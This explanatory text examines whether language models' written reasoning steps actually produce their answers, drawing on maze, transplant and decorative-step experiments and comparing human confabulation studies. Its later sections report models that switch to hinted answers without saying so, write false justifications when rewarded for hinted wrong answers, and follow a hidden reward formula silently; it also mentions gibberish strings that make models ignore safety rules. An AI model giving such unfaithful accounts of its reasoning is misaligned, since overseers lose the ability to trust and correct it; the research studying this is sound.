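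Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that these mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones, such as the direct route from Dallas to Austin. A single model may recite some passages from memory, answer some questions using shallow correlations, and answer others using a more general mechanism. Millière and Buckner point out that even the Othello model seems to work out the board from many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than from one consistent procedure.

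A shortcut can also override a sound mechanism. Kim and colleagues, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, found a circuit (a part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour) that handles syllogisms in the same way whatever they are about. But when a valid conclusion contradicted what the model had learned about the world, that knowledge could override the circuit. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion.

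Whether a model is right for the right reasons can vary from one question to the next. Suppose a lender's model has a mechanism that compares an applicant's income with her repayments, and also a tendency to refuse people from certain postcodes. For most applicants the two may agree, and the lender can't tell from its accuracy figures which one decided the case. They conflict when someone with a good income and low debts applies from one of those postcodes. The lender can find out in advance which one prevails by deliberately testing such cases, including ones that are rare in its records.

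## Do the steps a model writes out produce its answer?

Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that a loan applicant earns £2,400 a month and pays £1,500 of it towards debts, which leaves £900, and that the new instalment is £400. The model then answers that she can afford the loan. Most readers will assume that it reached its answer by these steps.

That assumption combines two claims. The first is that writing the text affected the answer, so the model might have answered differently without it. The second is that the text had this effect because of what it means, here that £900 is left. The text could affect the answer even if its meaning didn't matter. For example, someone who says "let me see" before answering a hard question may answer better because of the pause, and "give me a moment" would have worked just as well. Researchers can test the first claim by removing the text,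 and the second by changing only its meaning.

### Why writing steps helps

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A model with 40 layers has 40 stages of processing to produce its next token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a page of algebra. That isn't enough for some problems in which each step depends on the result of the last. One example is keeping track of a ball under one of three cups while someone swaps the cups 100 times. If a model can follow only five swaps before it has to produce a token, it will lose track of the ball. But if it writes down where the ball is after every five swaps and continues from there, it can follow all 100 swaps by writing 20 positions.

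Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, transformers that can write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, given certain assumptions about how precisely they store numbers. "Polynomial" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a 100-token question allows about 10,000 steps. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest way through a maze. Li and colleagues also proved that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problem grew.

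These theorems show what some transformer could do with the right weights. They don't show that training will find those weights, or that people could understand the text the model writes. A model could record that the ball is on the left by writing "banana", as long as it always read "banana" the same way.

### Dots and mazes

In 2024 Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, as Quanta Magazine reports. The dots can't record intermediate results, since a dot looks the same wherever the ball is. However, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) note in *State over Tokens* that each extra token slightly increases how much a transformer can compute, whatever the token is. The extra tokens let the model do more calculations side by side, but not a longer series of them. So dots might help with a problem that splits into many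 separate checks, but they wouldn't help a model follow the ball.

A year later, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group, tested whether the meaning of the steps matters. The researchers trained small transformers, each with about 380 million weights, from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. For each of 500,000 training mazes, they ran A\*, a standard search method that repeatedly extends the most promising route found so far, and recorded its steps. A line such as "create 3 4 c5 c7" means that the search has reached column 3, row 4, five moves from the start and an estimated seven from the goal. The models learned to write out such a search and then give the path. Since each line has an exact meaning, a program can check the whole search, which would be very hard with pages of ordinary English.

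These models often found a correct path after a faulty search. One model trained on cave-like mazes solved 56.2% of new mazes of that type, but the checker rejected its written search for nearly a fifth of the mazes it solved. Another model wrote a search that followed the rules but then gave a different path from the one the search had found in about 8% of its responses.

The researchers then shuffled the searches, so that each maze in the training data kept its own correct path but came with a search of some other maze. Models trained on this data wrote searches that went through walls or started from the wrong square, and the checker rejected every one. The table shows how many mazes they solved, both of the kind used in training and of a new kind with longer corridors. It also covers another experiment in which the team gave 50,000 mazes to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model already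 trained on ordinary text.

| Training data | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, new kind | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct searches and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped searches and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

A search of the wrong maze helped the small model about as much as a search of the right one, and far more than no search. On cave-like mazes, the wrong search helped much more than the right one. The model solved 89.1% of them with the wrong search and 56.2% with the right one. So writing steps can help a model even if the steps have nothing to do with its problem.

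This doesn't show that the model trained on correct searches didn't use their meaning, because that model has different weights. Another of the group's results suggests that it did. When the researchers swapped only some of the searches, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share of swapped searches approached 100%. If the model hadn't used information about which maze a search was for, a mixture should have done no harm. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the searches need to be consistent rather than correct. They may be right, but consistency could matter partly because it lets a model learn whether to rely on the text.

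The results for Qwen3-8B are quite different. Swapped searches did no better than paths alone, while correct searches raised its accuracy on the new kind of maze from 78.2% to 99.3%. On one cave-like type, however, training on paths alone did best, with 61.5% solved. Qwen3-8B solved only about 1% of familiar mazes before this training and 98% after training with swapped searches, so the paper treats its results as largely consistent with those for the small model. But Qwen3-8B improved just as much when trained on paths alone, so the swapped searches don't explain the improvement.

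### Steps that make no difference

The maze models were trained for that experiment to write out their searches. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the text that existing reasoning models write, mostly on mathematics problems. The study used eleven models with public weights, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

To score a step, they stopped the model just after it, asked for an answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full text. They then made small random changes to the numbers in the step and measured the probability again. They did this with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two effects:

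score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Both measurements are needed because a step may look unnecessary just because earlier steps already contain enough information to produce the answer. Suppose that changing the line "this leaves £900" lowers the probability of "affordable" from 95% to 94% if the earlier lines are intact, but from 70% to 31% if they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.39) = 0.20, so the model does use the line.

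Zhao and his co-authors call steps with very low scores *decorative*. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These steps were mixed in with others that mattered a great deal, and some of them looked like the model checking its work. In one example, the researchers had altered the earlier steps. A later check contained the correct result, but the model gave the wrong answer anyway.

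The team also removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's text and had it answer from what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when the team removed the highest-scoring ones. So the model's answers depend on some of the text, and the scores identify which parts fairly well.

The low-scoring steps may still have contributed something. The score measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately afterwards. A decision about which unknown to solve for might not affect that answer, but it could affect what the model writes next. Removing the step later wouldn't reveal this either, because the steps written with its help would still be there. Another of the team's experiments partly answers this objection. They trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 solutions with half the steps removed. On new MATH problems, it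 then wrote about a third less (488 tokens on average instead of 732) and still got 88% right. The model evidently didn't need many of the steps it used to write, even while working out a solution.

### Reasoning moved from one decision to another

The strongest evidence that meaning matters comes from an experiment in which researchers supplied a model with reasoning about the wrong situation. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to fetch a key and get through a locked door to reach a goal. At each turn, the model saw the grid, wrote its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down.

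The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that had originally followed the transplanted reasoning an average probability of between 60% and 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning they used. It gave the move it had originally chosen for the prompt between 13% and 17%. The model therefore relied more on text about a different position than on the grid in its prompt.

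They also inserted one sentence claiming that, on a second look, the correct move was the one the model currently ranked second. When the model gave less than 70% probability to the move it would eventually have made, the sentence switched its choice every time. When it gave that move at least 95%, the sentence still switched its choice 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the choice only 9.6% of the time, so the extra words alone can't explain the effect.

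However, the model may simply have repeated the last direction it read. A sentence such as "the correct move here is not left" would be a useful control, because it names a direction without recommending it. This objection is weaker against the transplants, because the shortest ones used only the first tenth of the reasoning, and the model typically didn't mention a possible move until about 30% of the way through. But it is odd that a transplanted tenth gave its move a probability of about 60%, when in ordinary runs the move the model eventually made had an average probability of only 35% during the first tenth of the text. The decisions in these pairs may have been unusual, which could explain the difference.

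Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model repeatedly as it wrote, and found that its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the model announced a move in the text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the second half may therefore be decorative in Zhao's sense. The text could still affect the choice at that stage, though, since inserting one sentence often overturned even a confident choice.

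### Reasoning, retrieval or storage

These experiments have led to rival accounts of what the written steps are. Bubeck says that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and he takes the steps to be reasoning. This explains why transplanting reasoning also transferred the move it led to, why changing a number in a high-scoring step affects the answer, and why correct searches helped Qwen3-8B with new mazes. It can also allow for decorative steps, since people's rough work includes many things they never use. The dots and the swapped searches are harder to explain. Bubeck could say that those models were specially trained and weren't reasoning. But the small maze model also did better after writing nonsense, so if it wasn't reasoning, better answers after writing steps are poor evidence that models reason in those steps.

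Kambhampati, who thinks that models retrieve and recombine worked examples from training, takes the text to be an aid to retrieval. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest that it works like an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone),

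and training teaches the model to write a suitable A for itself. The added text need not make sense to anyone. People have found strings of gibberish that get models to ignore their safety rules, for example. Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the words hardly matter as long as they bring something useful to mind.

His group calls this idea speculative. It fits the results from the dots and the small maze model. It also fits a result from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which had a model whose steps mixed English and Chinese. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the model's accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English. The transplants don't refute the idea, because a different prompt can lead a model to retrieve a different answer. But this flexibility makes the idea hard to test, since it allows the meaning of the text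 to matter a great deal or hardly at all. The idea is also unconvincing for problems like the cups, where the model has probably never seen that series of swaps and needs the ball's previous position to work out the next one.

Kambhampati recommends checking a model's answer itself rather than trusting it because of the reasoning written out with it, and this advice doesn't depend on his account of retrieval. He accepts that the reasoning may sometimes make sense to people, but thinks this may be a by-product of training on human writing. In a study by his group, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Checking the answer works for mazes but not for a refused loan, since nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid.

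Levy and colleagues treat the text as stored state, meaning the information that a process needs in order to continue. They ask you to imagine being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds you lose all memory of what you have done, and in each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down results that you needed later, perhaps in abbreviations that only you could read, and you would leave out most of the work you did in your head. A language model is in a similar position. If M is the model, Sₖ is the text after k rounds and ⊕ means adding a token to the end, then

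Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ).

Only the text carries anything new from one round to the next. (The software usually keeps some of the model's internal activity to save time, but the model could recompute all of it from the text.)

Levy and his co-authors use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, to show how little the text may reveal. A program can calculate each number from the ones before it:

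42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1.

The program needs the earlier numbers to get to 42, but someone who saw only the list would not see these multiplications. The program could also add ten to every number it wrote and subtract ten whenever it read one, so that its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would get the wrong values.

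This account explains the transplants. Putting another decision's reasoning after the prompt is like replacing the notes on the whiteboard, so the process continues from the wrong place. The account also explains how a model can depend on its text even though the text doesn't fully record how it got its answer. Levy and colleagues also cite the maze experiment as support, but it isn't clear that their account explains it. In the shuffled training data, a search carried no information about the maze it came with, even in coded form, so learning to write such searches wouldn't teach a model to store its progress in them. More likely, the searches gave the model extra room to calculate, as dots can, or made it easier to train in some other way.

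Stored state can also be in plain English. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on so much human writing may incline models to use words in their ordinary senses, and gpt-oss-20b followed the transplanted text much as a person might have. We can test for a private code by rewording the steps without changing their meaning. The answer should stay the same if the model was relying on the ordinary meaning. If it was using a code, rewording could destroy the information it needed.

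### From small models to the largest

The dots and swapped searches show that written steps can help without meaning anything relevant. They are weak evidence about the most capable models, which have learned from text in which the steps usually bear on the conclusion. Swapped searches were no longer better than no searches in a model of only 8 billion weights. Zhao's results are more informative about capable models because he tested models with up to 1.1 trillion weights. Larger models tended to write fewer decorative steps, though not consistently, and even the best of them wrote many. The transplant experiment used one fairly small model on one grid, so it needs repeating on other tasks.

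Larger models could also lose the connection between text and answer through later training. Developers often reward reasoning models for correct answers without checking the steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues did this with the model trained on cave-like mazes, its success rate on them rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another model trained on correct searches, that share stayed at about 98% on familiar mazes, so this kind of reward doesn't always weaken the connection. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages models to write faithful chains of thought.

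OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on those models. Using a summary instead wouldn't work, because deleting a sentence from it doesn't show whether the model used the corresponding part of the original.

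## Do people know the reasons for their own choices?

The steps a language model writes may have little to do with its answer, and people's accounts of their own thinking can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the loan officer says he refused the applicant because of her car loan. He remembers reading about the loan and honestly believes it decided the matter, but he actually refused her because of her postcode. His explanation is then a *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of why he did something. Some well-known experiments have persuaded many psychologists that a lot of our everyday explanations are confabulations.

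### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

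Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make that choice, such as the knit or sheerness of stockings. Another of their experiments supports this idea better than the stocking experiment does. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

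| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects (1 is a perfect correlation). Both groups were poor at identifying what had affected the other three judgements, and the readers did no better than the observers. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common knowledge about what affects people. They propose that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

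That is a sensible standard, but this experiment isn't a very good test of it. Each correlation is based on only five details, and the researchers compared group averages. A reader might know that spilled coffee bothers her much more than it bothers most people. An observer couldn't know this about her, but averaging would hide her advantage.

Newell and Shanks (2014) raise a more specific objection to the stocking study in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. They argue that position may have affected people only through a comparison of quality. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right, and each time prefers the new pair if it seems no worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. They compare her to someone who sees one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. We wouldn't say that the day of the week had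 unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

If this is right, position was an explanatory reason for the shopper's choice, but her motivating reason may have been that the last pair felt best. That pair was no better than the others, but a motivating reason can be false, as Othello's was. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal what caused a decision process rather than the process itself.

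This objection considerably weakens the stocking study, but it doesn't show that the shoppers' explanations were correct. If a shopper's rule was to take the pair she had just examined unless it was worse, "this pair is the best quality" leaves out the part of the rule that settled her choice. We also don't know whether she thought the last pair was better before the researchers asked her to explain her choice. We would have a better idea if they had asked shoppers to rate each pair as they handled it.

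The study may also have made confabulation unusually likely. A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks points out that identical stockings give people no good reason to prefer one pair, so almost any reason they offer will be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson themselves acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate.

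### What the left hemisphere said about the shovel

In the stocking study, we can only guess what the shoppers had in mind. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux had more control over this in the 1970s, when they studied people whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. After this operation, each hemisphere sees what appears on the opposite side of a screen and controls the hand on that side. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

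Gazzaniga and LeDoux briefly showed a teenage patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, so that his left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, useful for clearing snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that was speaking had seen the shovel but not the snow. In a similar test, the researchers showed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. He got up, and when they asked where he was going, he said he wanted to get a Coke.

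Here we know what led to the action, and we know that the speaking hemisphere had no information about that cause. The patients could have said "I don't know", but they gave a plausible explanation without hesitation. So someone can have no access to the cause of their action and not notice. Gazzaniga came to think that the left hemisphere, in healthy people too, contains an "interpreter" that constantly makes sense of what we do.

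The experiments give less support to that last claim. Few people have had this operation, and their epilepsy had often affected their brains for years beforehand. More importantly, the surgery cut the connection that might otherwise have carried information about the snow to the left hemisphere. The cases show how people explain themselves when such information is missing, but not how often it is missing in everyone else.

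### Defending a face one had not chosen

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested people with intact brains. An experimenter showed each participant two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. He then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of each participant's 15 choices, the experimenter used a concealed second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

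*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), which reports a later repeat of the experiment, gives the original's main figures. The 120 participants noticed 13% of the swaps immediately and 26% in total, including those they mentioned only afterwards. People who have caught one swap tend to look out for others, so Johansson's team also calculated the total without trials that followed a participant's first detection, which lowered it to about 20%. In the other 80% or so of cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect the researchers call *choice blindness*. Some participants mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings.

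Participants did better when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but they still noticed only 36% of the swaps. Making the two faces less alike had no significant effect. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. Johansson told BPS Research Digest, a British psychology news service, that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people had noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

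Johansson's team also compared people's explanations for swapped and unswapped faces, and found no significant differences in how certain, specific or emotional they were. The team suggested that people may be making up their explanations even when nobody has tricked them. That doesn't follow from the similarity, because one witness can accurately remember a car even if another describes the wrong car just as confidently and in as much detail.

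Lack of interest probably doesn't fully explain why people miss the swaps, though they may care too little about which of two strangers in a photograph is prettier to remember their choice. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, reports that earlier researchers had allowed for attention and engagement and still found that many people missed the swaps. However, choosing a face in a laboratory is very different from choosing a job.

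Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that participants who were handed a photograph and asked why they chose it were describing what they liked about it, which is easier than trying to remember their choice. They repeated the experiment with 30 students and added an interview of 17 to 45 minutes after one of the three swaps. The photograph stayed face down while the interviewer asked the student to picture the original two faces again and describe how the choice had happened, for example what they had looked at first. The interviewer never asked "why". After the interview, the student turned over the photograph.

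Students noticed 80% of the swaps after an interview (20 out of 25) and 33% without one (16 out of 48). These figures include swaps that students recognised only after the researchers revealed the trick. Students noticed 32% and 10%, respectively, as soon as they saw the photograph. The difference is large on either count, even though the students who had an interview had to remember the faces for much longer.

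However, the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have unintentionally encouraged the students to be suspicious. Petitmengin and colleagues say their recordings show no hints about the faces, but this doesn't rule out differences in tone or persistence. It would help to repeat the study with an interviewer who doesn't know which photographs were swapped.

The result's bearing on reasons is also less clear. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were based on reliable memories. But noticing a swap only requires remembering the face. A student could remember which woman he picked and still be wrong that he picked her for her smile. The same distinction limits what the original experiment can show, since someone who has forgotten which face she chose may still know what she generally finds attractive.

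### Reported weights and fitted weights

To test whether people know what mattered to them in a choice, researchers need options that really differ and a way to estimate what mattered without asking them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had both in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

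The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. In the standard model, a person values a home by multiplying its score on each attribute by the weight she gives that attribute, and adding up the results:

value = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weight₉ × score₉)

Suppose only two attributes matter to her, with a weight of 0.8 on size and 0.2 on the kitchen. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 1.0. A is worth 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 to her, and B is worth 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44, so she should choose A. With the weights reversed, A would be worth 0.26 and B 0.86, so she should choose B. The researchers estimated each person's weights by finding the ones that best fitted that person's choices. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, because only about 40% of participants seemed to use the full calculation.

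The average correlation between the weights people said they gave to attributes and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices, and the correlation was 0.57. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving out such participants lowered the three correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified every shortcut as one they had or hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

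Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each person in a new group all the choices that one original participant had made, and paid these observers according to how accurately they worked out that participant's weights. The observers' estimates had an average correlation with those weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. So people knew something about their own choices that a motivated observer couldn't infer from the choices themselves. This is a better test than the one with the job applicant because it compared individuals.

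Introspection may not fully explain the participants' accuracy. A participant might remember previous flats, or know that she hates traffic, and infer her weights from that. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't any more accurate, which is some evidence against this. Before publishing, the team asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80, so decision scientists seem to have become too pessimistic about self-knowledge.

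The design probably helped the participants, though. The tables named every attribute that could matter, and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. In ordinary life nobody lists the attributes for us, and some influences, like the order in which we see things, wouldn't be on such a list. The fitted weights also come from a simplified model of how people choose, so some of the disagreement may be due to errors in the model.

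Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how much insight people said they had into themselves. Someone's confidence that she knows her own mind is therefore weak evidence that she does.

### Giving reasons to other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two cognitive scientists, think we shouldn't expect the reasons people give to describe what goes on in their heads. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people evolved the ability to produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and the ability to assess reasons to avoid being persuaded too easily. On their view, most of our choices come from intuitions whose workings we can't observe, and we look for reasons when someone might want them. P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed fits this view well,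 because it justified his behaviour by making it seem sensible to the person asking.

Their theory predicts that we judge our own arguments more leniently than other people's. Mercier tested this in 2016 with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the choice-blindness researchers, Johansson and Hall. Participants solved short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. The researchers later presented one of these arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of the participants who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. So people can assess reasons quite well, but they often don't assess their own until they think those reasons are someone else's.

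One reply is that reasons can also guide choices, whatever they evolved for. In another comment on Newell and Shanks, Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and E. J. Masicampo agree that communication was probably the decisive advantage of conscious thought. But they had also reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's conscious thoughts and then measured their behaviour, and had found extensive evidence that conscious thoughts affect behaviour, especially when people have several options or must apply a general principle to a particular case.

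The need to justify a choice can give someone a reason for it. If the loan officer expects his manager to ask about a refusal, he may look for a defensible reason before he decides. If he finds the car loan and refuses the applicant because of it, the car loan is both his justification and his motivating reason. Mercier and Sperber can accept this, and they cite evidence that people lean towards options that are easy to defend. We can't infer from their theory how often people confabulate, though it explains why they would.

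### When to believe someone's account

We have the most reason to trust what people say about how much each consideration mattered to them when the options really differed, the considerations were in plain view, and they report soon after choosing. The people choosing homes were in roughly this situation. We have much less reason to trust such reports when the options were nearly equal, or when we ask about an influence that hardly anyone would think of, such as an item's position on a table. A detailed or confident explanation shouldn't reassure us much, since people gave equally detailed and confident explanations for choosing faces they had in fact rejected.

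How far we can trust someone's account of their reasons also depends on what they stand to lose by being honest. Morris and colleagues warn that people may not want to know about their social biases or admit to them. The loan officer can probably say how he weighs income against debt, but we should be more doubtful when he says that postcodes play no part. The lender could fit weights to a few hundred of his past decisions and compare them with the weights he reports. Researchers make similar comparisons with language models, so anyone who complains that we hold machines to a higher standard than people should want the officer to face the same check. If the fitted weight on postcode is large and he says it is zero, the lender should trust the fitted weight over his report, unless postcode is standing in for something else in the files that he did consider.

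## Do models' explanations name what moved them?

Researchers can test a language model's explanation by adding an influence to the question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. This is easier than checking a loan officer's explanation of his decisions, because the lender has to estimate from his past decisions how much weight he gave each factor.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with B. A researcher asks the same question again, but adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", and the model switches to D. Nothing else changed, so the added sentence caused the switch. She repeats this with many questions, keeps the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and counts how many chains of thought mention the professor.

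Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023 and concluded that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. Researchers have also used less obvious hints, such as worked examples whose correct answer is always the same letter, or a black square beside the correct option.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried such hints on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote a false justification for the answer without mentioning the hint.

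Those two models are now old. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it nearly always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the team apparently couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model. So a newer model can fail to mention a decisive influence, but we can't tell from this experiment how often that happens.

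### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint experiment treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so it may leave out the hint and still describe reasoning the model used.

They first repeated the experiment with three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. With two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the figure fell as low as 65% on one set of questions. They then ran other tests on the chains of thought that omitted the hint. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. By this test, more than 20% of these texts counted as faithful in many settings, and up to 72% did for the larger models with the black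 squares. Another test, which makes a model unlearn individual steps, counted as faithful at least half of the texts it could assess from one small model.

They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written steps. If D is the hinted answer, they compared two effects:

direct effect = P(D | hinted question, original steps) − P(D | original question, original steps)

indirect effect = P(D | original question, hinted steps) − P(D | original question, original steps)

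Here "hinted steps" are the steps the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the model gives D a probability of 10% with the original question and steps. If adding the professor's opinion to the question raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If instead replacing the original steps with the hinted ones raises it from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points, even though the professor appears nowhere in the text. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect of the professor hint in all three small models on every set of questions. The larger models' results were less consistent. When the hint was in a line of metadata, Qwen-3-32B's steps made the hinted answer *less* likely.

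This is good evidence that many of the silent texts affected the answers, but it is less clear that they were good explanations. Suppose a manager tells the loan officer that an applicant is a bad risk. The officer then searches her file for problems, finds the old car loan, and refuses her because of it. His report mentions only the car loan, which did lead to the refusal. But the manager's remark also mattered a great deal, and anyone who wants to know why he refused her would want to know about it.

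Zaman and Srivastava also had the models explain each answer many times, and calculated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. With 16 explanations, that chance was close to 90% for one model given the professor hint. They take this as a sign that the models often left the hint out for brevity. But a 13% chance of a mention in each explanation would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and someone who read only one explanation would then usually see no mention of the hint. With the black squares or the metadata, generating more explanations made little difference for the small models.

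All these rates are rough, because another model judged whether each text mentioned the hint. It detected only 31% of the mentions that Zaman and Srivastava found by hand, and only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. They repeated the first two tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They describe the original experiment as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. That seems right, and in many settings the model usually doesn't report it.

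### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A model can also give a wrong account of its own method when nobody has planted anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It uses two parallel routes. One estimates the answer at somewhere near 92, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. The model then answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

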